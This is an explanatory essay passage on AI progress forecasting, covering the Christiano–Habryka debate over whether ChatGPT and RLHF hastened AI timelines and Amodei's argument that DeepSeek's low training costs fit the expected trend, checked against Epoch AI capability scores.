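### The argument over ChatGPT and timelines

Within two months of ChatGPT's release, researchers began to argue about its effect on timelines (how soon very powerful AI will arrive). OpenAI made ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Paul Christiano had helped develop RLHF, and in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023) he defended that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI.

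He argued that RLHF had so far made little commercial difference, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF as it became more valuable. He thought ChatGPT had attracted so much attention mainly because it was built for conversation and easy to try, and because most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

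Christiano also thought that later spending would partly undo a delay. If people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less now, then increase spending more abruptly when they discover what it can do. On this view, ChatGPT made some investment happen earlier, and its total effect on timelines is smaller than the initial rush suggests.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF had mattered a great deal to ChatGPT's success, and that this success had drawn large sums into AI and pushed Google and Microsoft into a race. Christiano doubted that the public's enthusiasm had added even $10 billion to OpenAI's value, since investors were also paying for GPT-4 and other products. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

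Christiano's question distinguishes investment that came earlier from investment that would not otherwise have happened. If ChatGPT only led investors to spend $20 billion one year earlier than they would have, developers had that money for one extra year.

Evidence from the following years supports parts of both positions. Habryka was right that a great deal of money would follow, and chip sales in 2023 rose well above their earlier trend. But total capital spending at the largest cloud companies fell slightly that year, and the best ECI score barely moved, so the money did not quickly produce better models. Christiano's argument implies that growth would slow after the early investment. No slowdown has appeared, though a separate speedup from reasoning models could have hidden one.

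### Amodei's argument that DeepSeek was on trend

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what people should have expected. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability by about a factor of four each year. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, came out most of a year after developers had trained the American models it resembled, so it should have cost three to four times less. Amodei also judged V3 to be somewhat weaker, by an amount worth roughly another factor of two:

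expected saving = about 4 (a year of better methods) × 2 (a weaker model) = about 8

Amodei said Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that meant $40 million, an eightfold saving would give $5 million, close to the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. Amodei had an interest in concluding that DeepSeek was on trend, because he ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls on chips. His factors of four and two are also rough estimates, and slightly different ones would put DeepSeek ahead of the trend or behind it.

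Epoch AI's scores, which came later, support his view on capability. R1 scored 139.7, a level the trend line for the best reasoning models had reached by about 14 November 2024, 67 days before R1's release. Kimi K3 was further behind, as the line had reached its score about five months before Moonshot released it.

An on-trend result can still change what companies do. A trend can be used to predict roughly when somebody will reach a given cost or capability, but not who it will be. Amodei thought the new fact was that a Chinese company had been first to demonstrate the expected savings. An American manager might have given a Chinese rival a 30% chance of matching o1 by early 2025. Once R1 was out, that manager had to treat such a rival as a certainty, even if the industry's average progress had been perfectly predictable.

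The fall in chip companies' shares suggests that many people didn't know the trend or hadn't acted on it. R1 also gave other developers something to copy, which a forecast could not, and customers could point to its lower prices when asking their suppliers to cut theirs.

Competition could help sustain the trend. If every developer works hard because it expects the others to keep improving, capability may rise smoothly, with no break after any particular release. The trend would then already include the effect of competition, so extending it would not show what developers would have done without rivals.
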